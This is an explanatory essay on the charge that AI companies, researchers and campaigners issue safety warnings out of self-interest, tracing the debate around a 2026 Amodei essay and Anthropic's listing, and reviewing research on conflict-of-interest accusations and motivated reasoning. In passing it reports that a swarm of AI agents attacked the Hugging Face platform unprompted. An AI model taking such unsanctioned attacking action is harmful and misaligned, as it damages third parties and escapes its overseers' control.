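# Explaining AI safety warnings by self-interest: the cynical view and its limits

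## What the cynical view says and whom it accuses

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), study it or campaign about it have warned for more than a decade that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. A common reply is the cynical view that self-interest explains what people in AI say, so listeners can disregard their statements. This reply has mild and harsh versions, which lead to very different conclusions. An essay from September 2026 drew nearly all of these versions in response.

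### An essay and a stock-market listing

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable AI models. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up.

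Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

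Amodei's plan had three steps. First, frontier AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies, but the other two steps depended on rivals and governments.

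Rivals quickly agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right." Outlook India pointed out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The essay placed reactions on a range from "marketing ploy" to the complaint that pacing was far too little.

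The timing of the warnings raised suspicion, because Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, examined what the companies had to gain and pointed to the coming listings and the politics of the midterm elections. Amodei's supporters answered that he had been warning about AI for years, as Hindustan Times noted in *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. That article also quoted Altman's remark that this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready to list before 2027, and the article explained even this call for caution commercially, as a dig at a competitor.

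Both camps could quote the essay. Amodei wrote of prudence over profit, and acknowledged that such advocacy had brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture (an industry getting rules made to its own advantage). He also wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without loss of commercial advantage. A sympathetic reader can take that as a practical way to sell the plan to rivals, who have to join it, while a hostile reader will take it as the plan's purpose.

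Governments have also explained the warnings cynically, but they contradict each other about who benefits. ABC News reported that Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quoted, described the warnings as an attempt to hold China down and preserve an American monopoly.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, becoming the first frontier AI company to list, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). No company had ever raised more in a stock-market debut. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at about $97. Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, but on 3 December they reached a record of $122.18, valuing the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, as Channel NewsAsia reported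 in *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

On the day of the debut, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he set out five principles for legislation and claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. He also disclosed that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model pursues what its makers intend (Avery Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

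Amodei has a conflict of interest, meaning that he stands to gain or lose by what others believe, whether or not this affects what he says. An estate agent on commission has one when telling a buyer that the roof is sound, even if the agent is honest and right. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake The Paypers valued at some $150 billion at the offer price. They may have to wait up to a year before selling, whereas other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

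The founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the company's votes, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. This protects Amodei from impatient investors, but he still has his own stake in the company. That stake could give him a reason either to issue warnings or to avoid them, since a warning may frighten investors as easily as impress them. On the first trading day after the September essay, an index of AI-related companies fell by about 3 per cent, as the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Почему призыв затормозить ИИ привел к распродажам сектора* (2026).

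### The people under suspicion

Company heads attract most of the suspicion, but it also falls on their employees, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and has publicly given alarming odds of disaster. It extends to former employees, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started a non-profit to warn about AI. Academics are suspected too. The blog Astral Codex Ten names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind today's AI.

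The last group is non-profits that depend on donors worried about AI. In the hostile opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Charles Wilcox (2026) singled out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives grants and places fellows in newsrooms. One of its funders is the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early backer of Anthropic.

These people warn that companies could lose control of AI systems, that criminals or terrorists could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the systems could disrupt economies. The gravest warning is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike that left no survivors would be an existential disaster, but a flood that destroys a town is not, because survivors can rebuild.

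No single motive fits all of the accused. A founder has shares, a charity has donors to please, and a retired professor has at most a reputation to protect. Astral Codex Ten, which rejects the accusation, lists three motives that cynics most often attribute to the companies: making the product sound powerful, distracting from harms that AI already does, and securing rules that shut out competitors. None of these easily applies to an academic with nothing to sell, so cynics need another motive to dismiss Hinton or Bengio on similar grounds.

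The accused also want different things. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while Coxon called for a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does and supports several of his proposals, but finds even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". These disagreements do not prove that anyone is sincere, but they do mean that evidence about what suits Anthropic is not automatically evidence about what suits its critics.

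### Three grades of the cynical view

The replies to Amodei differ less in tone than in how much they ask a listener to throw away. They fall into three grades:

1. The interests of AI companies colour some of what those companies say.
2. A company's warnings carry no information about whether AI is dangerous.
3. Every statement by anyone in AI, inside the companies or outside them, is bought or self-serving.

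Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is a good example of grade 1. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, and he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects that every proposal in the essay happens to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei's worry was not strong enough to delay the listing. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He concludes from this that governments should impose the oversight, not that the danger is invented.

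Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as the military use of AI. Even if she is entirely right about the companies' priorities, her criticism doesn't change how likely extinction is.

Self-interest can influence what people say even when they aren't lying. Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants, usually without the reasoner noticing. For example, a football supporter may watch a replay and sincerely see a dive where everyone else sees a foul. Amodei's sequel may contain another example in his theory that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, and can do so more effectively when it leads. This belief is very convenient for the head of a leading AI company. It may also be true, and Amodei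 himself concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Grade 2 is the much stronger claim that a company's warnings carry no information. On this view, someone who has just read Amodei's essay should be exactly as worried as before, because Anthropic would have issued the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous. Rod Trent (2026) came close to this in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* when he called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and said the essay's timing "was not subtle". A year earlier, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Reed Albergotti (2025) had summed up the charge as the claim that safety talk is "a mere commercial tactic", but he concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

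The most careful argument of this kind is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about the six-week delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its prospectus. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, so outsiders cannot check how much time it gave up. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the second essay, but the post does not credit the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

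All of this is fair, but it still falls short of grade 2. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is getting information from an interested party by looking for statements that would be risky to fake. Someone who really believed that a company's words carry no information would have no reason to separate those statements from the rest.

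Grade 3 extends the suspicion to everybody. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a partisan American blog, opens by telling readers that however cynical they are, "you are not cynical enough". It describes the AI safety field as controlled by Amodei and his associates, and outside auditors as only legally separate from Anthropic. Wilcox's suspicion covers think tanks, advocacy groups and journalism grants. Neither writer says outright that everyone in AI is bought, but together they leave few people whose word could be trusted.

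The cynical view is right that AI safety is a small field in which people share funders, employers and friends, as Karpf also says. Wilcox is entitled to ask who pays for reporting on AI. But Karpf treats the field's smallness as a reason for government oversight with legal force, whereas Hot Air treats it as proof that the oversight would be a takeover by Anthropic. The shared ties are a reason to demand disclosure and evaluators with other backers, but they do not show that any particular evaluator's findings are false. Anyone who holds grade 3 consistently would also have to discard reassurance along with alarm, including that of Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, who says he is not worried and runs an AI company.

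Grade 1 is ordinary caution, which most people apply without thinking of themselves as cynics. A patient whose surgeon earns a fee for each operation may well ask another doctor before agreeing to one. The patient does not conclude from the fee that nothing is wrong, or assume that the other doctor is in on it. At grade 2, the patient treats the surgeon's advice as worthless. At grade 3, the patient assumes that other doctors are in on it too, and so has no one left to ask. People who hold the cynical view have to show how far logic and evidence justify going beyond grade 1.

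## How the accusation spread and why it persuades

Most critics who answered Amodei's essay in September 2026 used explanations that were several years old. Some came from academics who distrust technology companies, and others from investors and politicians who oppose regulation. In experiments, an accusation of self-interest has lowered people's belief in a scientific claim about as much as a flaw in the research behind it. This may be one reason these explanations spread.

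### From criti-hype to the open letters

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. As the commentary site House of Ethics explains, he meant criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a start-up announces that its driverless lorries will soon take over the roads, and a critic responds with a book about the millions of drivers who will lose their jobs. The critic seems to oppose the start-up, but has accepted its sales pitch without checking whether the lorries work.

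Vinsel's complaint that critics were gullible did not require anyone to be lying, but later writers turned it into an accusation about motive. House of Ethics describes criti-hype as a "highly effective business model" that runs on fear. Vinsel was a guest on Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which Vice introduced by describing such predictions as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

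The term soon reached the industry. In a February 2023 post on X, LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay as an "excellent paper". He defined criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers and mirrors the hype of its advocates.

Within weeks, AI risk was front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Because the heads of the leading companies were telling the public that their technology might kill everyone while still building it, it was natural to ask what they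 stood to gain from the warning.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru and other co-authors had already answered the pause letter by pointing to the harm existing systems were doing. Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, then challenged the extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, housing discrimination, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. They argued that companies were directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from these harms, and urged officials not to "fall for this maneuver". They also dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer as toothless.

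Part of Bender and Hanna's argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives. They objected that nobody could test OpenAI's claims about its model GPT-4, because OpenAI would not disclose the training data. They also held that language models understand nothing. Their case that wrongful arrests deserve attention doesn't depend on motive either.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, had made a more personal accusation in April 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, labelling Altman's warnings "AI Panic Marketing". She argued that calling a product the most important and frightening in history makes it attractive to investors and recruits. She took this reasoning from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that people who accuse Facebook of being able to manipulate any voter are also telling advertisers that it can persuade any customer.

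The marketing explanation doesn't fit people who have no AI product and want to shut the industry down. Weiss-Blatt had a second label for them, "AI Panic as a Business". She applied it to Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just argued in *Time* for drastic international limits on AI. In her view they were worse than Altman, because panic was their product and their source of income. She also reported that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021. Her second label extended the accusation from companies to campaigners, and Wilcox did the same in 2026.

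Critics focused on another motive that autumn, as the British government prepared an international summit on AI safety and Biden prepared an executive order on AI. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun, whose employer released its models in this way, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Their argument was that a law requiring expensive tests before a model's release would help rich companies, because volunteer projects could not pay for the tests.

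By the end of 2023, critics had therefore accused the companies of all three motives that Astral Codex Ten would later list.

### The accusation reaches Washington

JD Vance took up the point about competition at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks after he became vice-president. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments ought to ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a fair question to ask about any company, and asking it does not assume an answer.

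A few months later, the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz championed in the Senate. Its supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Anthropic opposed the moratorium as "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic then endorsed a California bill, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

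Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and later published it as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark believed that when people turn the light on AI, they instead find a real creature, powerful and hard to predict. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

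The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

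Sacks could have found support in Clark's words. Clark had told his audience that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that people in the field should tell far more of the public what worried them. A suspicious reader will see a lobbying plan in this. But Clark had also urged the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish details about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These demands would bind Anthropic too, so they would be odd coming from someone who only wanted to burden competitors.

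Clark had himself accused some people of "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. Each man thus believed that the other side was trying to manipulate public opinion for gain.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and differed slightly in some. He would have preferred a single federal standard, but did not expect Congress to act quickly. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and warned that without such rules AI might get the kind of reactive, restrictive regulation that the nuclear industry got.

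A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) answered the complaint about start-ups in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". The exemption is the better argument because anyone can read it in the law. With the remark about customers, Amodei answered an accusation of self-interest by appealing to self-interest, and so asked readers to judge Anthropic by what suits it.

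Amodei also praised recent remarks by Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the country should maximise the good and minimise the bad. Only eight months earlier, in Paris, Vance had given his warning about incumbents. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) described Amodei's statement as a response to Sacks. The statement reads as both a defence and an attempt to make peace with the administration.

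Others quickly took sides. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, read Sacks's post as a sign of frustration that had been building for months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Axios raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, noting that Sacks and some of his White House colleagues came from wealthy technology interests, and that Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance a technology it claimed to fear.

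Sacks thought that Anthropic's interests led it to overstate the danger of AI, but Liron Shapira, a commentator who considers AI extremely dangerous, accused the company of leading people to underestimate it. As Albergotti reported, Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but complained that by building AI anyway, they made it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. He called this "tractability washing", which means making a dangerous problem look more manageable than it is.

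### Altman changes sides

In April 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". His own company had issued similar warnings, and three years earlier Weiss-Blatt had used him as her first example of the same practice. This doesn't settle whether he was right about Anthropic, but it shows how easily a company can use the accusation to embarrass a competitor.

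In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on "All In", the podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) noted that Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts. Baker's story was hearsay about a private conversation, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants, but it illustrated Sacks's theory in a memorable way.

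The reactions to Amodei's September essay brought these older accusations together. Shoker's objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from military AI resembles Bender and Hanna's 2023 argument. Trent's remark about Anthropic's marketing department resembles Weiss-Blatt's criticism of Altman, and the suspicion at Hot Air that outside auditors would work for Anthropic's benefit resembles Sacks's theory. After the stock-market listing in November, critics could also compare the dates of Amodei's essays with a share price.

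### One explanation with opposite uses

Bender and Hanna want governments to regulate AI companies more strictly to protect the people AI already harms. Sacks wanted fewer rules, especially from the states, so that start-ups could grow. The three agree on hardly anything else, but they all say that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them.

The two camps disagree about how the companies benefit. Bender and Hanna think that frightening talk helps companies escape serious regulation, because officials waste their effort on imaginary threats and settle for empty promises. Sacks thinks that it produces regulation, which companies like Anthropic then use against smaller competitors. Both could be partly right if a company wanted light rules for itself and heavy ones for others. But someone who accepts both theories still needs to say which rules the company is seeking and which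 it is avoiding. Otherwise, any law Anthropic supports or opposes will count as proof of the same scheme.

Critics with different politics came to share this suspicion, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be, because they had read and interviewed one another. LeCun recommended Vinsel's essay. Weiss-Blatt quoted Vinsel, LeCun and the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant in a single article, and added a criticism from Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst. Vinsel later interviewed Bender about AI hype on his podcast, as New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype* records.

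These contacts do not show that one critic persuaded another. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) set out to map a new field of research on hype, which they consider a central force in how people imagine the future. But no study appears to have traced how this accusation spread, so any account of who got it from whom is conjecture. Sacks may have taken it from Ng or LeCun, or he may have reached it on his own. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and an investor could easily apply that idea to AI.

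### Why an accusation of self-interest works

Few people can check for themselves whether an AI system might escape its makers' control. Most people have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. An accusation about motive helps them choose whom to trust, and they can understand it without knowing anything about AI.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such accusations matter. The researchers gave 439 American college students a questionnaire containing twelve scientific claims, mixed with others to disguise the study's purpose. They invented the topics or chose unfamiliar ones so that nobody would begin with a firm opinion. Each student read six claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, then rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale.

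One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students then read that the scientist behind it had failed to use a control group, which is a flaw in the research. Others read that he had been a paid consultant for the powder's maker for over eight years, which is a conflict of interest. In other versions, he had fabricated data in this study or an earlier one, had a degree from a university with low standards, or had a reputation for sloppy work.

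The flaw in the research lowered the average rating by 0.63 points and the conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. The difference was not statistically significant, although the researchers had expected the flaw to do more damage. Divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied, these effects are d = 0.44 and d = 0.41. Fabricated data in the same study had an effect of d = 0.51, which was also not significantly larger. The two criticisms of the scientist's competence made no significant difference.

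In a second experiment, 199 American adults aged 23 to 83 answered the same questionnaire online, and their answers showed that the first result was not limited to psychology students. The conflict of interest had an effect of 0.58 and the flaw in the research 0.39. The difference was again not significant, so the experiment does not show that the conflict did more damage.

Barnes and colleagues show how much the accusation changes opinions but leave open how much it should. They do not claim that the participants were foolish, because a payment from the manufacturer may be a good reason for caution. They do mention one worrying use of the accusation. According to earlier research they cite, 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim that conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

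AI warnings differ from the foot-powder example because the conflict of interest is less obvious. The consultant praised his client's product, so everyone could see how the payment might have influenced him. Amodei says his own product could be dangerous. To see a conflict of interest there, a listener must first accept, rightly or wrongly, that fear sells or that regulation hurts rivals. The experiments therefore show how strong the accusation can be when the interest is obvious. It may be weaker against AI companies, though a critic's confident explanation of how fear sells may make up for that.

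van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, studied a related situation, in which the person with the conflict of interest is the critic. They wrote sixteen short news articles, each about a real scientific finding. In each article a scientist made a claim, and a second expert called it debatable. In half of the articles this critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that makes weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory. The researchers also varied whether the critic was an expert in the right subject. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how far they trusted the original scientist and how far they believed the claim.

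The first sample consisted of 105 Australian psychology students. They believed the claim slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (average rating 6.06 versus 5.67, d = 0.21). The paper's results show a small effect on their trust in the original scientist (d = 0.15), but its abstract reports none. The critic's interests made no significant difference overall in the other two samples, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australians, all recruited online. Participants in all three samples responded to the critic's expertise.

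Participants in the third sample also rated how much they trusted the critic, averaging 3.96 for a critic with a vested interest and 4.95 for one without (d = 0.40). So they could notice the interest and trust the critic less for it without believing the original claim any more than before.

These results are compatible with those of Barnes and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. Barnes and colleagues told people outright that the person making a claim had a conflict of interest, and measured belief in that claim. Van Antwerpen and colleagues mentioned a critic's interest in passing, often only by naming an employer, and measured belief in someone else's claim. Their weaker results could come from the subtler wording, from the change in whose interest was mentioned, or from both. An experiment that varied the two separately could separate their effects.

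If the findings carry over to AI, an accuser has an advantage. Saying that Anthropic profits from fear may lower people's belief in its warnings, while a passing mention that the accuser invests in technology may do little to restore it. But neither team studied AI, or any subject on which people already have strong political loyalties. Trump's supporters and opponents might react very differently to an accusation from Sacks.

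Opinion polls offer only indirect evidence of how many people hold the cynical view. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Some of them may think the companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors, while others may think the companies play it down to keep selling. To measure the cynical view, a pollster would have to ask people which of these they believe and whether they think the danger is real.

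### When everything is hype

Some fierce opponents of the AI industry think the accusation is a poor way to fight it. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, describe AI as a weapon in the hands of the powerful, and they do not think today's language models can plot or desire anything. They accept that there is plenty of hype and that false claims need correcting, but they worry that critics spend too much effort calling AI a bubble or a scam, or calling warnings of doom advertising.

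Blix and Glimmer begin by defining hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim about what the tool can do. But they think the most urgent questions about AI are political, and that the answers often don't depend on how well it works.

Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department's use of AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose views conflict with American foreign policy. The system will certainly flag some of the wrong people, and a critic who talks about hype will conclude from these errors that the government has bought a bad product. Blix and Glimmer reply that the errors help the government frighten people, because everyone has a reason to keep quiet if nobody knows whom the system will flag next. They object to the system's purpose, so making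 it more accurate would not answer their objection.

Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that promises of automation are advertising, but add that the customers are employers, whose staff hear the claim that AI can replace them as a threat. That threat can hold down pay even if the AI does the work badly, since many companies will accept worse work at a much lower price. Blix and Glimmer compare this to fast fashion, which has taken over much of the clothing market even though the clothes fall apart within months.

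They conclude that people should not disregard a statement just because it is a lie, since a lie can reveal what the liar is trying to do. This undermines the cynical view even for readers who share all its suspicions. If Anthropic's warnings were advertising, a critic of the industry would still want to know what the company was selling, to whom, and what the buyers meant to do with it. Someone who has learned to dismiss every dramatic statement about AI as hype may never ask these questions.

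Blix and Glimmer's argument works best for harms that even a mediocre AI system can cause, such as unjust deportations and falling wages. But a system too weak to escape human control cannot wipe out humanity, so anyone assessing the risk of extinction has to address the technical question of what AI can do, or soon will be able to do, and cannot answer it by examining the companies' motives.

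## Four meanings of "they say it because it serves them"

When critics say that people warn about AI because it serves them, they may mean any of four things:

1. Lying: the speaker does not believe the warning.
2. Motivated reasoning: the speaker believes the warning because believing it brings rewards.
3. Selection: the speaker formed the belief honestly, but companies, donors and the media promote people who hold it.
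4. Usefulness: the warning benefits the speaker, whatever caused it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and only the claim of lying implies that the speaker is dishonest. Nadia, an invented researcher, works on AI safety at a charity whose donors fear AI. Most of her friends work in the field, and journalists and conference organisers seek her out as an authority on the danger. If everyone became convinced that AI was harmless, she would lose her salary, her status and perhaps some of her friends. She tells a journalist that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe.

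### Lying

Nadia is lying if she privately thinks the chance is far below one in ten, even if one in ten turns out to be right, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A gap between what she tells the public and what she says or does in private would be evidence of lying. If she wrote to a colleague that the figure is absurd but good for donations, that would be strong evidence. Her salary is much weaker evidence, since the charity pays it whether or not she means what she says.

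In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling". He was finally provoked by an Anthropic report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He compared the report to a car maker announcing that its trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist.

Newport argued that if the companies believed their warnings, the only moral response was to stop work immediately and try to stop every other company too. If they did not believe them, in his view, they were frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

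He did not say which explanation was true. The companies' decision to keep building AI doesn't prove that they disbelieve their own warnings. Someone who shares Amodei's theory that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour can sincerely fear AI and still build it.

By September, Newport had come to favour belief as the explanation. Anthropic employees had just said in public that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. In his response, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he called the people who expect extinction "true believers". He wrote that the more he talked to sources connected to Anthropic and OpenAI, the more he thought that commitment to futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour. He also saw money as a possible motive, because OpenAI's interest in a stock-market listing may have put its staff under pressure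 to do well on the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Newport did not name his sources, and he was explaining reckless experiments more than public warnings. Still, his September view is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders invented the danger.

Giving up the charge of lying also made Newport no friendlier to AI insiders. He argued that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He called for outside intervention because insiders were "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". A critic can therefore accept that insiders are sincere and want more regulation as a result. Newport also denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, meaning AI far too capable for people to control, because he thinks enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. That is a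 technical claim, and its strength doesn't depend on whether insiders are sincere.

### Motivated reasoning

Suppose instead that Nadia means what she says, but would have settled on one in fifty if her career had not depended on the danger. The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained how this can happen without the person noticing in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case seems good enough.

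The bias enters when people search their memories for facts and rules that support what they want to believe, and overlook other things they know. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures. Because the successes really happened, the student's optimism feels objective.

In one experiment that Kunda describes, people read an article about caffeine and disease. Those with reason to dislike its conclusion, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine was harmful, found the article less persuasive than other readers did and listed fewer strengths in the research. But they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger and which were weaker. In another experiment, researchers got people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. These people then rated it only 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5, so they did not fully believe their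 own praise.

People can also shift their beliefs further toward what suits them when the question is vague. Kunda reports that people are more likely to think themselves above average on a vague trait than on a clear one, and that this tendency shrinks when researchers define the trait specifically. The chance of an AI catastrophe is vague, and nobody can look it up, so someone with a reason to prefer a high or a low estimate can find respectable arguments for it.

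It is less obvious which estimate the staff of an AI company would prefer. The coffee drinkers resisted evidence that their habit was harmful, so people who build AI for a living should resist evidence that AI is dangerous. But they may also want to feel that their work is important, which could pull them towards alarm. A cynic who puts Amodei's warnings down to motivated reasoning has to show that the wish to feel important is stronger than the wish to feel harmless. Nadia's rewards clearly favour alarm, though she presumably also does not want to die in the catastrophe she predicts.

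Andrew Ng, who had accused large companies of spreading fear to hold back open-source AI, later described how rewards might change people's minds. His letter to readers in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* first lists direct incentives to spread fear, including the chance to play saviour by offering a safe product or to sell services that help companies comply with new rules. He then says he has seen people start with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. In his account, they then keep going because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

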